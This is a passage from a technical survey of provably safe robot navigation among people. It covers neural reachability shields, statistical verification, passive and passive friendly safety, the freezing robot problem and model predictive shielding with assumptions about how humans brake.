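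If the second inequality fails by at most $\delta$, $V_\theta$ falls no faster than $\delta$, so the robot stays safe for a time $T$ if $V_\theta$ starts above $\delta T$. For instance, an error of 0.1 metres per second over five seconds requires an extra half metre of margin.

Standard training penalises positive and negative residuals equally, so it does not push the errors to the cautious side. Even a tiny residual would not ensure this. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) proves that, in problems without an opponent, a function that satisfies the equation at almost every state can be too optimistic but never too cautious. The error can lie in a crease of the function, where random samples almost never fall.

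*ConDR* changes the training to favour cautious errors. The network's output is $\ell$ minus a positive amount, so the first inequality always holds. The training penalises violations of the second inequality and aims for a small safety margin beyond it. A further penalty stops the network from classifying every state as unsafe, which would satisfy both inequalities and is what happened without the penalty.

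To estimate the remaining error, *ConDR* samples 200,000 states and times and calculates a bound $\delta$ that holds for 99 percent of them, with 99.9 percent confidence. The next table gives this bound and the share of the state space that the network classifies as unsafe after the correction:

| Game | Variables | True unsafe share | DeepReach: $\delta$, unsafe share | ConDR: $\delta$, unsafe share |
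|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative position | 3 | 8.6% | 0.018, 11.6% | 0.004, 9.7% |
| Two vehicles, absolute positions | 6 | 7.4% | 0.056, 12.9% | 0.033, 9.4% |
| Three cooperating vehicles | 9 | unknown | 0.083, 37.9% | 0.054, 24.7% |

The first two rows describe the same game, so comparing them isolates the effect of adding variables. For ConDR, the bound becomes eight times larger, and the corrected unsafe set goes from 12 to 28 percent too large. In the third row, much of the increase may be real, since three vehicles can collide in more ways than two.

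Even a small error rate can lead to many collisions. In the six-variable game, ConDR classified only 0.06 percent of the unsafe states as safe. Yet when it was used as a shield without the correction, 7.8 percent of encounters with a learned opponent ended in a collision, although all of them started from states known to be safe. The collision rate was 9.8 percent with DeepReach and 16 percent with no shield. Shielded vehicles probably still collide because a least-restrictive shield intervenes only when the state reaches the edge of the safe set, where most of the errors are. The evasive action also depends on the slope of $V_\theta$, which can be wrong even where the classification is right.

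### Testing with random encounters

Another way to recover a guarantee is to test the network and its evasive policy together. The designer draws random states that the network classifies as safe, simulates an encounter from each and counts the failures. If $n$ independent encounters all end safely, the true share of failures is at most $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$, provided that

$$(1-\epsilon)^n \le \beta.$$

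About 2,300 encounters are enough for a limit of 1 percent and a one-in-ten-billion chance of error, but a limit of one in a million takes 23 million. If there are failures, the designer can raise the threshold for $V_\theta$ and test the smaller safe set.

Feng and colleagues applied this kind of test, with the 1 percent limit, to the quadrotor at the gate. Their value function classified 3.73 percent of the state space as safe, and the test confirmed 3.65 percent. The test confirmed no safe states for ISAACS or for DeepReach with predictive control.

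The required number of encounters does not depend on the number of people, and each simulation takes only a little longer with every extra person. But the result becomes less informative because dangerous arrangements make up a smaller share of the samples. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a 20 by 20 metre hall and the designer places people at random. One person is within 3 metres of the robot in about 7 percent of samples, two people are both that close in 0.5 percent, and three are in 0.035 percent. With two people, a shield could fail every time both are nearby and still meet the 1 percent limit.

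The designer can draw more samples from crowded scenes, but the guarantee then applies to that mixture of scenes. It also applies only to the simulated opponent, so a real person who moves differently, within the same limits, may cause a collision that the simulated one did not.

### Checking each manoeuvre before it is needed

The robot can also check each action while driving. Before the shield passes an action, the network proposes an evasive manoeuvre that would follow it. The computer tests whether this manoeuvre avoids every place the people could reach in the meantime and ends in a state that the designer has already proved safe, such as standing still under passive safety. If it does, the shield passes the action; otherwise, the robot carries out the last manoeuvre that passed.

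If every manoeuvre the network proposes must pass a safety test, the proof no longer depends on the network. A badly trained network proposes manoeuvres that fail the test, so the robot stops more often but is no less safe. Testing a five-second manoeuvre in steps of a twentieth of a second takes 100 distance checks per person. However, checking a fixed plan makes the robot more cautious.

Simulating against one learned opponent is quicker but proves much less, and the same is true of checking only one step ahead. Feng and colleagues used a one-step check for a simulated racing car. The filter sampled possible actions, predicted the value after each and chose the safe one closest to the planner's command. The car had no collisions in 50 trials, while the unfiltered planner crashed in about half. The filter still relied on the network for everything beyond the next step, and the only obstacles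 were the track walls.

### Certifying every state

A full proof has to bound the error at every state. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) does this with a solver that searches for a state and time at which the residual exceeds a chosen limit. If the solver finds one, the network trains further and the search starts again. If the solver proves that none exists, the designer can use the limit to derive a set that is certain to contain every unsafe state.

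*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) also combines a search for counterexamples with formal verification. Its training procedure first learns a model of the robot's motion from data, so the proof applies to that model and not directly to the robot.

*Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) shows most clearly how much computation such proofs need. They divide the full range of states and times into small cells and calculate a guaranteed bound on the residual in each. Their fully certified example, a game with random noise and a single state variable, required 202,081 cells for the lower bound on the value and 239,406 for the upper bound. They also trained networks for problems with three, four and ten variables, but compared these networks with reference solutions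 instead of certifying them.

With one state variable and time, 202,081 cells are about 450 per dimension. At the same resolution, a robot and one person, described together by three state variables and time, would need about 40 billion cells, and a robot and two people would need about $4 \times 10^{18}$. A looser error limit or better-chosen cells would reduce these numbers, but each added person would still multiply the work. The network makes the value function small enough to store, but the proof still has to cover the whole state space.

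### One more person

A network for a robot and two people has no input for a third. Applying it to every pair among the three would leave the same kind of gap as the pairwise methods. A proof for two people therefore does not extend to three, and the designer has to train a new network and repeat the verification. (A filter that also tracks the robot's beliefs about each person needs even more inputs.)

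*Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies a two-robot network to each neighbour separately. This works for any number of neighbours without retraining, but it does not close that gap.

The designer can instead train the network for the largest group the robot might meet and represent any missing people as too far away to matter. If more people than that come near, the robot needs another response, such as stopping.

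Jang and Xiao developed a network for a varying number of obstacles that do not move. Its input includes only obstacles close enough for the robot to reach within the horizon, and they prove that leaving out the rest does not change which states are safe. The network accepts up to six obstacles. If there are more, the method replaces pairs of obstacles with larger discs that cover both, which can only make the robot more cautious.

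Extending this to people would be difficult. The network would have to consider everyone who could meet the robot within the horizon. If the robot moves at 1 m/s, people walk at 1.5 m/s and the horizon is five seconds, that means everyone within at least 12.5 metres, which could easily be more than six people in a busy hall. Merging two people into one disc would also no longer be cautious, because they can walk apart and the disc may not cover both a second later.

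## Does it scale better to bound where people could walk and brake in time?

Bounding where people could walk scales much better in computation. Before each movement, the robot checks that it could brake to a stop without entering any place the people around it could reach in the meantime. Checking ten people takes about ten times as much work as checking one, whereas in the joint game every extra person multiplies the work by thousands or millions. But the guarantee is weaker, because people can still walk into the robot once it has stopped. The robot also has to slow down a lot when many people are nearby.

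### Checking that the robot can stop

Liu, Roehm and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*, describe a version for wheeled robots that they developed at the engineering company Bosch and the Technical University of Munich. At each step, the robot's ordinary controller proposes a speed and a turn rate. The shield adds full braking to the end of this proposal, which gives a short motion that ends at rest at time $t_{\text{stop}}$. It then calculates the area $R_{\text{rob}}(t)$ that the robot would cover at each moment of the motion, and the area $R_i(t)$ that each person $i$ could cover. The shield approves the proposal if

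$$R_{\text{rob}}(t) \cap R_i(t) = \emptyset \quad \text{for every person } i \text{ and all } t \in [0, t_{\text{stop}}].$$

If any of these areas overlap, the robot finishes the last motion that passed, which ends in braking. The robot starts at rest and every approved motion ends at rest, so it always has a stopping motion that the shield has already checked. The argument therefore holds for an unlimited time, although each check covers only the next second or two.

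The robot can therefore set off across the 20-metre-wide hall, even though no plan for the complete crossing would pass the safety check. The check only has to show that the robot can make its next stop safely, and a person can walk less than 2 metres in the time the robot needs to make that stop.

### Passive safety and passive friendly safety

The method guarantees passive safety, meaning the robot is at rest if anyone touches it. The designer needs to know only how fast people can move. Even in the corridor where two people close in from both sides, the robot can pass the test by standing still.

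However, passive safety also allows a robot to stop directly in front of someone who is hurrying round a corner. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, therefore also study *passive friendly safety*, under which the robot must stop early enough to leave other people room to stop too. If a person moves at up to $V$, reacts within a time $\tau$ and can slow down at a rate of at least $b_o$, the gap must be larger than

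$$\tau V + \frac{V^2}{2b_o}$$

when the robot comes to rest. For someone who walks at 1.6 m/s, reacts within half a second and slows down at 2 m/s², this is 1.44 metres.

The stronger guarantee requires more knowledge about people. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing*, list what the designer must know in each case. Avoiding fixed obstacles requires no information about movement, passive safety requires a top speed, and passive friendly safety also requires a minimum braking rate and a maximum reaction time. The reaction time is hard to establish for pedestrians, since someone looking at a phone may not react at all. The robot has then left enough room, but a collision can still happen. (What follows if people are expected to brake is a separate question.)

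Both guarantees also depend on the robot detecting everyone within reach. Phan and colleagues studied robots with blind spots between their sensors and used assumptions about the size and shape of obstacles to work out where an undetected one could be. The robot brakes if any of those places lies in the region it might need for stopping.

### Why it is enough to check people separately

The braking check avoids the weakness of the pairwise methods because the shield fixes one manoeuvre first and then tests it against everybody. The robot's area is clear of all the people's areas together exactly when it is clear of each one:

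$$R_{\text{rob}} \cap (R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_N) = \emptyset \iff R_{\text{rob}} \cap R_i = \emptyset \text{ for every } i.$$

This holds even if the people coordinate, since each of them still has to stay within their own reachable area.

Computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of people. The shield calculates the robot's area once, then calculates and compares one area per person at every moment it checks. It doesn't have to solve anything again when somebody joins or leaves the group.

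The shield can reject fewer safe proposals by testing several braking manoeuvres, including some that steer, and approving a proposal if any one manoeuvre avoids everybody. Each extra manoeuvre adds a round of comparisons.

### Body parts in microseconds

A single disc is too crude a bound for someone working beside a robot arm. *SaRA*, by Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, presents a software tool that divides the body into 14 parts and encloses each in a ball or a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends). The tool predicts how far these shapes could spread before the arm stops.

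The software predicts where a person could move in three ways. The first uses only a top speed. A joint at $y$ that can move at up to $v_{\max}$ will, after time $t$, be in a ball of radius $v_{\max}t$ around $y$. The second also uses the joint's current velocity $\dot y$ and a limit $a_{\max}$ on its acceleration, which gives a ball of radius $a_{\max}t^2/2$ around $y + \dot y t$. The software enlarges both balls to allow for measurement errors. The third assumes that the person may stretch out an arm or leg completely in any direction. Each prediction contains every movement that its assumptions allow, so the robot may continue if any of the three stays clear of the robot's arm.

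Schepp and colleagues set the limits for a hand at 2 m/s and 50 m/s². With these limits, the acceleration-based ball is the smaller one for only the first 0.08 seconds. For the torso, with a limit of 20 m/s², it is smaller for the first 0.2 seconds. Measuring velocity therefore helps mainly when the robot can stop very quickly. In their experiments, the arm took 0.19 seconds to stop on average and 0.53 seconds at most.

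The experiments used a real six-joint robot arm and a motion-capture system that tracked one person's upper body. The person approached slowly, punched towards the end of the arm, tried to headbutt it and put down a box beside it. The arm stopped in time whenever a collision was possible. Calculating all three predictions and comparing them with the arm's movement took 22 microseconds on average and at most 98.

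Robot controllers typically send a new command every 500 to 4,000 microseconds. Even at the slowest measured speed, the calculation could be done for five people in the shortest cycle and about 40 in the longest. These figures are extrapolated from tests with one person, which is plausible because the calculation for each person does not depend on where the others are.

### Robots among simulated pedestrians

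Liu and colleagues use the same idea to make robots less cautious among walking people. Their model limits a pedestrian's speed to 2 m/s and acceleration to 0.6 m/s². With the speed limit alone, and allowing for measurement errors, someone walking at 1 m/s could be anywhere within 2.1 metres of the starting point after one second. The acceleration limit narrows this to a circle with a radius of about half a metre, centred 1 metre ahead of the starting point. A robot can then follow close behind or drive alongside.

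Liu and colleagues compared the model with video recordings of 420 pedestrians on a street in Zurich. In 98.8 percent of 20,084 test cases, the person stayed inside the predicted area for the full 1.6 seconds. In 229 of the failures, the person moved faster than 2 m/s, and in the other 12 they changed direction too quickly. Each extra person makes a failure more likely. If failures were independent, at least one person in a group of ten would leave the predicted area in 11 percent of cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model suits places where people can be required to walk, such as factories.

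They then simulated a robot crossing a hall in which 25 or 60 people walked around a loop. The robot could drive at up to 1.5 m/s. They compared their shield with two others. One used a fixed safety field from an international standard for personal care robots, which makes the robot slow down and then stop as people come closer. The other made the robot brake in time for people who might walk in any direction at full speed. The robot's average speeds, in metres per second, were as follows:

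| Shield | 25 people: with / across / against the flow | 60 people: with / across / against the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety field | 0.64 / 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.27 / 0.31 / 0.10 |
| People may walk in any direction | 0.73 / 0.63 / 0.21 | 0.25 / 0.21 / 0.05 |
| Acceleration limit as well | 1.04 / 0.91 / 0.45 | 0.92 / 0.65 / 0.15 |

The robot never touched anyone while moving, and it always reached its goal. But against the flow of 60 people, even the best shield allowed an average of only 0.15 m/s, so a 23-metre journey took over two and a half minutes. With people who might walk in any direction, it took almost nine minutes. The simulated people tried to avoid the robot, so people who made less effort to avoid it might have slowed it further.

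### A proof that a computer has checked

The argument for passive safety is short, but it is easy to overlook a case, such as a person changing direction between two of the robot's decisions. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved passive safety with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. They supplied the main ideas of the proofs, and KeYmaera carried out 85 percent of the steps automatically.

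They examined the *dynamic window approach*, a common navigation method in which the robot drives along circular arcs and chooses only arcs on which it can still stop. Suppose the robot has speed $v$, can accelerate at up to $A$ and brake at $b$, and makes a decision at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. Obstacles move at up to $V$. The robot may then accelerate or choose a new arc if its distance from the nearest obstacle is greater than

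$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + V\frac{v}{b} + \Big(\frac{A}{b}+1\Big)\Big(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon(v+V)\Big).$$

The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can come while the robot brakes. The last term covers the time until the robot's next decision, during which it might be accelerating. A robot that is moving at 1 m/s, can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s², and makes a decision every 0.05 seconds needs 0.6 metres of clearance if nothing else moves, and 1.7 metres if obstacles can move at 1 m/s.

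If the nearest obstacle is 25 centimetres away, as it might be in a doorway, the same formula limits this robot to about 0.6 m/s when the obstacle is fixed and 0.12 m/s when it could move at 1 m/s.

Mitsch and colleagues handle several obstacles in two ways. Their basic model has one obstacle, whose position can be reset to any point each time the robot makes a decision. The proof holds for every position, so it also holds for whichever of many obstacles is nearest. This version uses the same top speed for all of them, so one cyclist in the hall would force the robot to assume that every pedestrian could move as fast as a cyclist. In the second version, each obstacle $i$ has its own top speed $V(i)$, and the robot must satisfy the condition for all $i$. The theorem covers any number of obstacles, so an extra person adds one more comparison while the robot is driving but requires no new proof.

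Further versions allow for errors in the robot's position and speed and for brakes that work less well than expected. Another lets obstacles change speed and direction at any time between the robot's decisions. Mitsch and colleagues also describe a monitor that compares sensor readings with the model while the robot drives. If someone moves faster than $V$, the monitor can stop the robot, but the original proof no longer applies to that encounter.

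### How often there is room to drive

The robot still needs free space, even though the check takes little computation. Suppose it drives at 1 m/s, takes a tenth of a second to react and brakes at 1 m/s². It stops after 1.1 seconds, and a person walking at up to 1.6 m/s can cover 1.76 metres in that time. If contact occurs when the centres of the robot and the person are 0.6 metres apart, nobody may start within 2.36 metres of the robot's stopping point. Checking only the moment when the robot stops is enough, because people here can move faster than the robot, so anyone who could touch it earlier could also follow it to that point.

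If people are placed independently and at random, with an average of $\rho$ per square metre, the probability that a circle of radius $r$ is empty is

$$P = e^{-\rho \pi r^2}.$$

The table gives this probability for three speeds. Slower driving helps because it gives people less time to move before the robot has stopped.

| People per square metre | Robot at 1 m/s (2.36 m clear) | Robot at 0.5 m/s (1.56 m clear) | Robot at 0.1 m/s (0.92 m clear) |
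|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42% | 68% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 22% | 59% |
| 0.55 | under 0.01% | 1.5% | 23% |
| 1 | under 0.01% | 0.05% | 7% |

A density of 0.05 is one person per 20 square metres, which most people would call almost empty. Even then, the robot is allowed to drive at full speed less than half the time. These probabilities are for a single moment, and the robot is less likely to keep full speed throughout a longer journey. If everyone stood still at that density, it could drive 10 metres in a straight line without slowing down in only 4 percent of arrangements.

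Passive friendly safety needs still more space. If a person takes 1.44 metres to stop, as assumed earlier, the radius of the circle around the stopping point grows to 3.8 metres. At 0.05 people per square metre, that circle is empty 10 percent of the time instead of 42 percent.

People in real crowds are not spaced at random. Groups leave larger gaps between them, while strangers tend to spread out, which makes large gaps rarer. The direction people walk in matters more. With the acceleration limit that Liu and colleagues use, the robot could drive at 1 m/s among 0.2 people per square metre up to roughly 40 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent in the table. This helps explain why their shield was so much faster in the simulations.

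### The freezing robot problem

Once a scene is complex enough, the planner classifies every path ahead as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. Researchers call this the *freezing robot problem*. Trautman and Krause (2010) described it in *Unfreezing the robot* as a weakness of existing navigation methods.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) explains that cautious predictions for many people can combine to block every movement the robot could make. More precise predictions seem to be the obvious solution, because they would leave gaps between the people.

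Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that predicting each person's path is not enough, even if every prediction is exact. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot has to stop or go around the whole group. In reality, the people would probably have moved apart to let it through. Better predictions for each individual cannot solve this problem, so the planner also has to account for how people respond to the robot.

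Trautman tested this idea in 488 runs in a university dining hall at busy times. At densities close to one person per square metre, a planner that assumed people would cooperate by making room performed about as well as human operators steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted people's movements without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. A simpler planner based on the dynamic window approach was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

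That last result is consistent with the proof by Mitsch and colleagues for the same type of planner. Their theorem guarantees that a robot with the right safety distances will not be moving when contact occurs, but not that it will get through a crowd. Trautman's results also do not prove the safety of the cooperative planner, which relies on people making room.

Estimates of the density at which freezing becomes a problem vary with the planner and the definition. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, cite earlier experiments in which performance became three times worse between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while robots came to a complete stop only at 0.55. They argue that a robot can behave similarly with only one person nearby. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a doorway wide enough for both, but the robot gives way because its prediction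 does not allow for the pedestrian moving over. *Frozone* (2020) aims to reduce freezing at densities of up to one person per square metre without relying on cooperation, but the paper notes that freezing is hard to avoid completely in denser crowds.

The braking rule restricts the robot at lower densities than these, because it assumes everyone could turn towards the robot at full speed. At 0.2 people per square metre, it keeps the robot below normal speed 97 percent of the time.

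### Is slowing down a failure?

But a robot in a crowd arguably ought to slow down. At 0.2 people per square metre, someone could nearly always step into the path of a robot moving at 1 m/s before it could stop, so its safety at that speed would depend on nobody doing so. Careful drivers slow down beside a crowded pavement for the same reason. At this density, the robot can still move safely at 0.1 m/s in 59 percent of arrangements. Mitsch and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can reasonably require a robot to cross an intersection if something blocks its way forever.

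This reply is convincing when people might turn towards the robot at any moment, but less so when they are walking steadily in the same direction. In the simulations with 60 people, taking their movement into account raised the robot's speed with the flow from 0.25 to 0.92 m/s, which means much of the slowness came from the model rather than from real danger. Stopping can also cause problems, for example if the robot blocks a doorway that people need to use.

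Slowing down also doesn't guarantee that the robot will eventually arrive. Mitsch and colleagues prove that a robot can cross an intersection with one moving obstacle, but only by assuming that the obstacle never drops below a minimum speed. Otherwise, the obstacle could stop in the robot's way. Passive safety needs only an upper limit on people's speed, however many there are, but guaranteeing progress also requires assuming that they will leave the robot enough room at some point.

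## What can be guaranteed if people are also expected to brake?

If people also brake to avoid collisions, a robot can guarantee that none happen, even after it has stopped. It can also drive closer to people than it could if they might keep walking. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021), Inala, Ma and colleagues prove such a guarantee for one robot and one person. The guarantee holds only if the person brakes when nothing else is sure to prevent a collision. With several people, the guarantee also depends on what they expect of each other.

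### Model predictive shielding

The proof builds on *model predictive shielding*, a single-robot method from Bastani's *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019). Each time the robot's controller proposes an action, the shield simulates that action and then a backup policy, such as full braking, for up to $k$ steps. It does this instead of calculating a safe set in advance.

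The simulation has to end in a *safe equilibrium*, a safe state in which the robot can remain indefinitely. Examples include a parked car, a hovering quadcopter and a walking robot that stands upright. A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy leads from it to a safe equilibrium within $k$ steps, without passing through the failure set. The shield allows the proposed action if the next state is recoverable and otherwise uses the backup policy.

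The proof is the usual one for a shield, with the recoverable states as the safe set. The robot starts in a safe equilibrium, and the backup policy always keeps it on a safe path to another.

The check requires one short simulation per decision, and its computing time grows in proportion to $k$. If the computer runs out of time, the shield can treat the state as not recoverable, which is always safe.

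Bastani tested the method on a cart that has to roll to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. A neural network learned the task in runs of 200 steps and then had to perform it for 1,000. Its safety rate fell to almost zero without the shield but stayed at 100 percent with it. A shield without the recovery policy was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it had to stay close to an equilibrium.

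Bastani's proof requires an exact model of how the robot moves. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to partly random motion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned model and accepts states that are recoverable with high probability.

Another weakness is that stopping can waste time when the robot could have steered round the obstacle. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a planner that searches a few steps ahead for the most useful evasive action. The planner considers only actions that lead to recoverable states, so the original backup policy remains available and the proof still holds. In 13 benchmark tasks, the new shield intervened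 76 percent less often than the standard version, and the robot's total reward was 29 percent higher. The planner's computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

### Three assumptions about the person

When a person is nearby, the robot cannot simulate a single future, because it doesn't know what the person will do. Inala and colleagues assume that the person has some goal, such as reaching the other side of a road, and plans for the worst the robot might do. If $\hat{\mathcal{U}}^R$ is the set of robot actions that the person anticipates, the person chooses a sequence of actions

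$$\mathbf{u}^{H*} \in \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}^H}\ \min_{\mathbf{u}^R \in \hat{\mathcal{U}}^R}\ J(x, \mathbf{u}^H, \mathbf{u}^R),$$

carries out the first one and then plans again. The function $J$ measures how well the encounter goes for the person. The robot knows neither $J$ nor $\hat{\mathcal{U}}^R$, so the proof relies on three assumptions about them.

One assumption is that a collision is infinitely bad for the person, so $J = -\infty$ if one occurs. The person will then always prefer a plan that avoids a collision under every robot action they anticipate over one that doesn't.

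The person must also anticipate the robot's backup action, $u^R_0$. For example, if that action is to slow down without turning, the person has to allow for the robot doing so at any moment.

Finally, a person who has no plan certain to work must take an action from a *human backup set*, $\mathcal{U}^H_0$. In the driving experiments, this set contained every action that slowed the car by 0.5 to 1 unit of speed per unit of time while steering up to 18 degrees to either side. The robot's backup was to slow down at the 1-unit rate without steering.

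A set of possible actions is easier to justify than a single action, because nobody knows exactly how hard a particular driver will brake. The designer can enlarge the set to be more cautious, but it must not include actions that let the person keep moving forever, because the robot could then never show that the encounter ends safely.

Under these assumptions, a person who has a safe plan doesn't have to brake and can speed up or cross in front of the robot.

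*Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault*, an earlier version of the paper, explains the name *safety modulo fault*. The designer chooses the backup actions so that a person who causes an accident by not taking them could reasonably be considered at fault. This resembles responsibility rules for traffic, but the designer specifies what the person should do in an emergency instead of listing everything the robot may do.

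### Braking from both sides

With a person in the scene, a safe equilibrium is a safe state that does not change while both sides take their backup actions:

$$x \notin \mathcal{F} \quad\text{and}\quad x = f(x, u^R_0, u^H) \ \text{ for every } u^H \in \mathcal{U}^H_0.$$

A state is recoverable if the robot's backup action leads from it to a safe equilibrium within $k$ steps, without a collision, for *every* sequence of actions from the human backup set. In the driving example, a safe equilibrium means both cars are at rest and not touching.

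Suppose the robot in the hall drives at 1 m/s towards someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. The robot brakes at 1 m/s², and the person slows down at 2 m/s² or more. The robot stops within half a metre and the person within 0.56 metres, so a gap of about 1.1 metres is enough. If the person might keep walking, the robot needs a gap of 3.1 metres to avoid contact by retreating, or 2 metres for passive safety.

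Much of this advantage depends on the person reacting quickly. If they take half a second to respond, they walk another 0.75 metres before braking, and the necessary gap grows to 1.8 metres. Passive friendly safety would require 3.3 metres with the same figures, because it gives the person time to react and brake after the robot has stopped.

The robot can't simulate every sequence in the human backup set, because there are infinitely many. Inala and colleagues instead calculate a set of states, $X_t$, that contains everything that could happen by step $t$. An *over-approximation* $F$ of the dynamics turns each set into the next:

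$$X_{t+1} = F(X_t, u^R_0, \mathcal{U}^H_0).$$

The proposed action replaces $u^R_0$ at the first step. The set $F$ returns may be too large, but it must include every possible state. The shield approves the proposal if no $X_t$ overlaps the failure set and $X_k$ contains only safe equilibria.

A simple way to do this is to store a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The following table shows these *intervals* for a car that initially travels at 2 units of speed and brakes in a straight line at between 0.5 and 1:

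| Time | Speed | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.75 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.5 | 2 to 3.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 to 4 |

The horizon $k$ has to cover at least 4 units of time here, because the shield must allow time for the slowest permitted braking. The robot has to stay clear of every place the car could occupy until that braking ends.

Steering makes the intervals less accurate. The car can end up far ahead or far to one side, but not both, because turning reduces how far forward it gets. Separate intervals for the two directions form a rectangle that includes positions the car cannot reach. The shield may therefore reject a recoverable proposal, but it will never accept an unrecoverable one.

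### Why the guarantee holds

The proof treats the robot and the person as taking turns, which is a reasonable approximation if the time steps are short. The person has a *safe plan* if some sequence of actions avoids a collision in every situation they anticipate. The proof shows that whenever it is the person's turn, either the state is recoverable or the person has a safe plan.

This is true at the start, when both are at rest. Suppose the person has a safe plan at some later turn. Since a collision is infinitely bad, they follow such a plan, and no collision occurs. If the shield allows the robot's proposed action, the new state is recoverable. If the robot brakes instead, the person's plan already allows for this, so the rest of it still works.

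Now suppose the person has no safe plan. The state must then be recoverable, and the person takes a backup action. If the shield allows the robot's proposed action, the new state is also recoverable. If the robot brakes instead, both have taken backup actions and are still on a path the shield has checked. The same argument applies at every turn, so they never collide.

The state does not have to remain recoverable. A person with a safe plan may walk to a place where braking would no longer prevent a collision, perhaps because they can get across before the robot arrives. The robot then keeps braking until the state is recoverable again. During that time, its safety depends on the person's plan, which works only because the person anticipated that the robot would brake.

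### Tests with simulated and real drivers

Inala and colleagues tested the shield in three simulated driving tasks. The robot's car had to merge with traffic from another lane, cross an intersection, or turn left across oncoming traffic. In each task, the robot and the human driver competed to get through first.

They compared three controllers. An aggressive controller drove to its goal as fast as possible and ignored people. A predictive controller searched for a sequence of actions that made progress without a collision, assuming the person would keep the same velocity. The third was the aggressive controller with the shield added.

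The simulated drivers followed a standard model of pedestrian behaviour in which people are pushed away from obstacles and pulled towards their goals. Each result was an average over 100 runs. The aggressive controller collided very often and the predictive controller less often. The shielded controller had no collisions and took slightly longer than the aggressive one but much less time than the predictive one.

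Inala and colleagues then asked 18 people to drive the human's car with the arrow keys, putting safety first but trying to reach their goal before the robot did. The shielded robot was again much faster than the predictive controller, but this time it had collisions, and the predictive controller was somewhat safer. Inala and colleagues call their shield "almost as safe".

In these tests, the robot moved exactly as its model predicted and knew where the other car was. If the shield's software was correct, the theorem rules out collisions with anyone who meets the three assumptions. The collisions therefore suggest that some of the drivers did not meet those assumptions.

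The earlier version of the paper acknowledges that real accidents contradict its assumptions. It explains that a driver may fail to take an available safe action, for instance because they didn't see the other car, or may fail to anticipate what the other car does. The keyboard tests do not show how often each happened.

The tests also made the assumptions harder to meet, because a crash in a computer game is not infinitely bad and arrow keys are a clumsy way to brake and steer. Inala and colleagues had also set the shield to be as aggressive as possible without causing collisions with the simulated drivers, who were perhaps more predictable than real ones. The collision rate is therefore weak evidence about real roads, where drivers have more to lose but may be distracted.

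The predictive controller had no proof of safety, but it had fewer collisions than the controller with a proof because it left more room for mistakes. When people's reactions are uncertain, a guarantee that relies on them can be less useful in practice than ordinary caution.

Inala and colleagues propose making the shield more conservative and adjusting it to data from real drivers. This would help, but the data may not include everything people do, a problem they raise about learned models of human behaviour. Their method at least needs less data, since the designer only has to know how people act when a collision is close.

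### Choosing a different backup

Stopping is not always the best backup action, because a stationary car on a motorway is itself a danger. Inala and colleagues therefore also tested a backup that pulls over to the right-hand lane before stopping. With simulated drivers, the shielded car was always safe and again faster than the predictive controller.

They also designed a backup manoeuvre for intersections, in which the car drives out before braking if it is inside the intersection when the shield intervenes. This made the journey slightly longer, but the car never stopped in the intersection. The proof still holds with such changes if the other driver anticipates the new manoeuvre. That is harder to assume of a pedestrian watching an unfamiliar robot, who may expect it to slow down but not to swerve first.

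### Extending the proof to several people

Inala and colleagues also ran simulations with several people, but their theorem covers only one person. The following extension to $N$ people uses the same argument but does not come from their papers.

Each person $i$ has a backup set $\mathcal{U}^i_0$, which can differ between a pedestrian and a cyclist. A safe equilibrium is now a state in which the robot and all the people are at rest and no two of them are touching. A state is recoverable if everyone can take any of their backup actions and reach such an equilibrium within $k$ steps, without contact on the way.

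Everyone has to come to rest, because a person who is still moving could hit someone who has already stopped. The horizon therefore depends on whoever takes longest to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² stops in 0.75 seconds, but a cyclist at 5 m/s with the same braking takes 2.5 seconds. With one cyclist in the hall, the shield needs a horizon of at least 2.5 seconds for everybody.

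The three assumptions must hold for each person. In addition, a safe plan now has to avoid the other people as well as the robot. The proof can then follow every pair, whether it consists of the robot and a person or of two people. At each turn, one of two things must be true of the pair:

- both can take their backup actions without touching each other; or
- at least one of them is a person with a safe plan.

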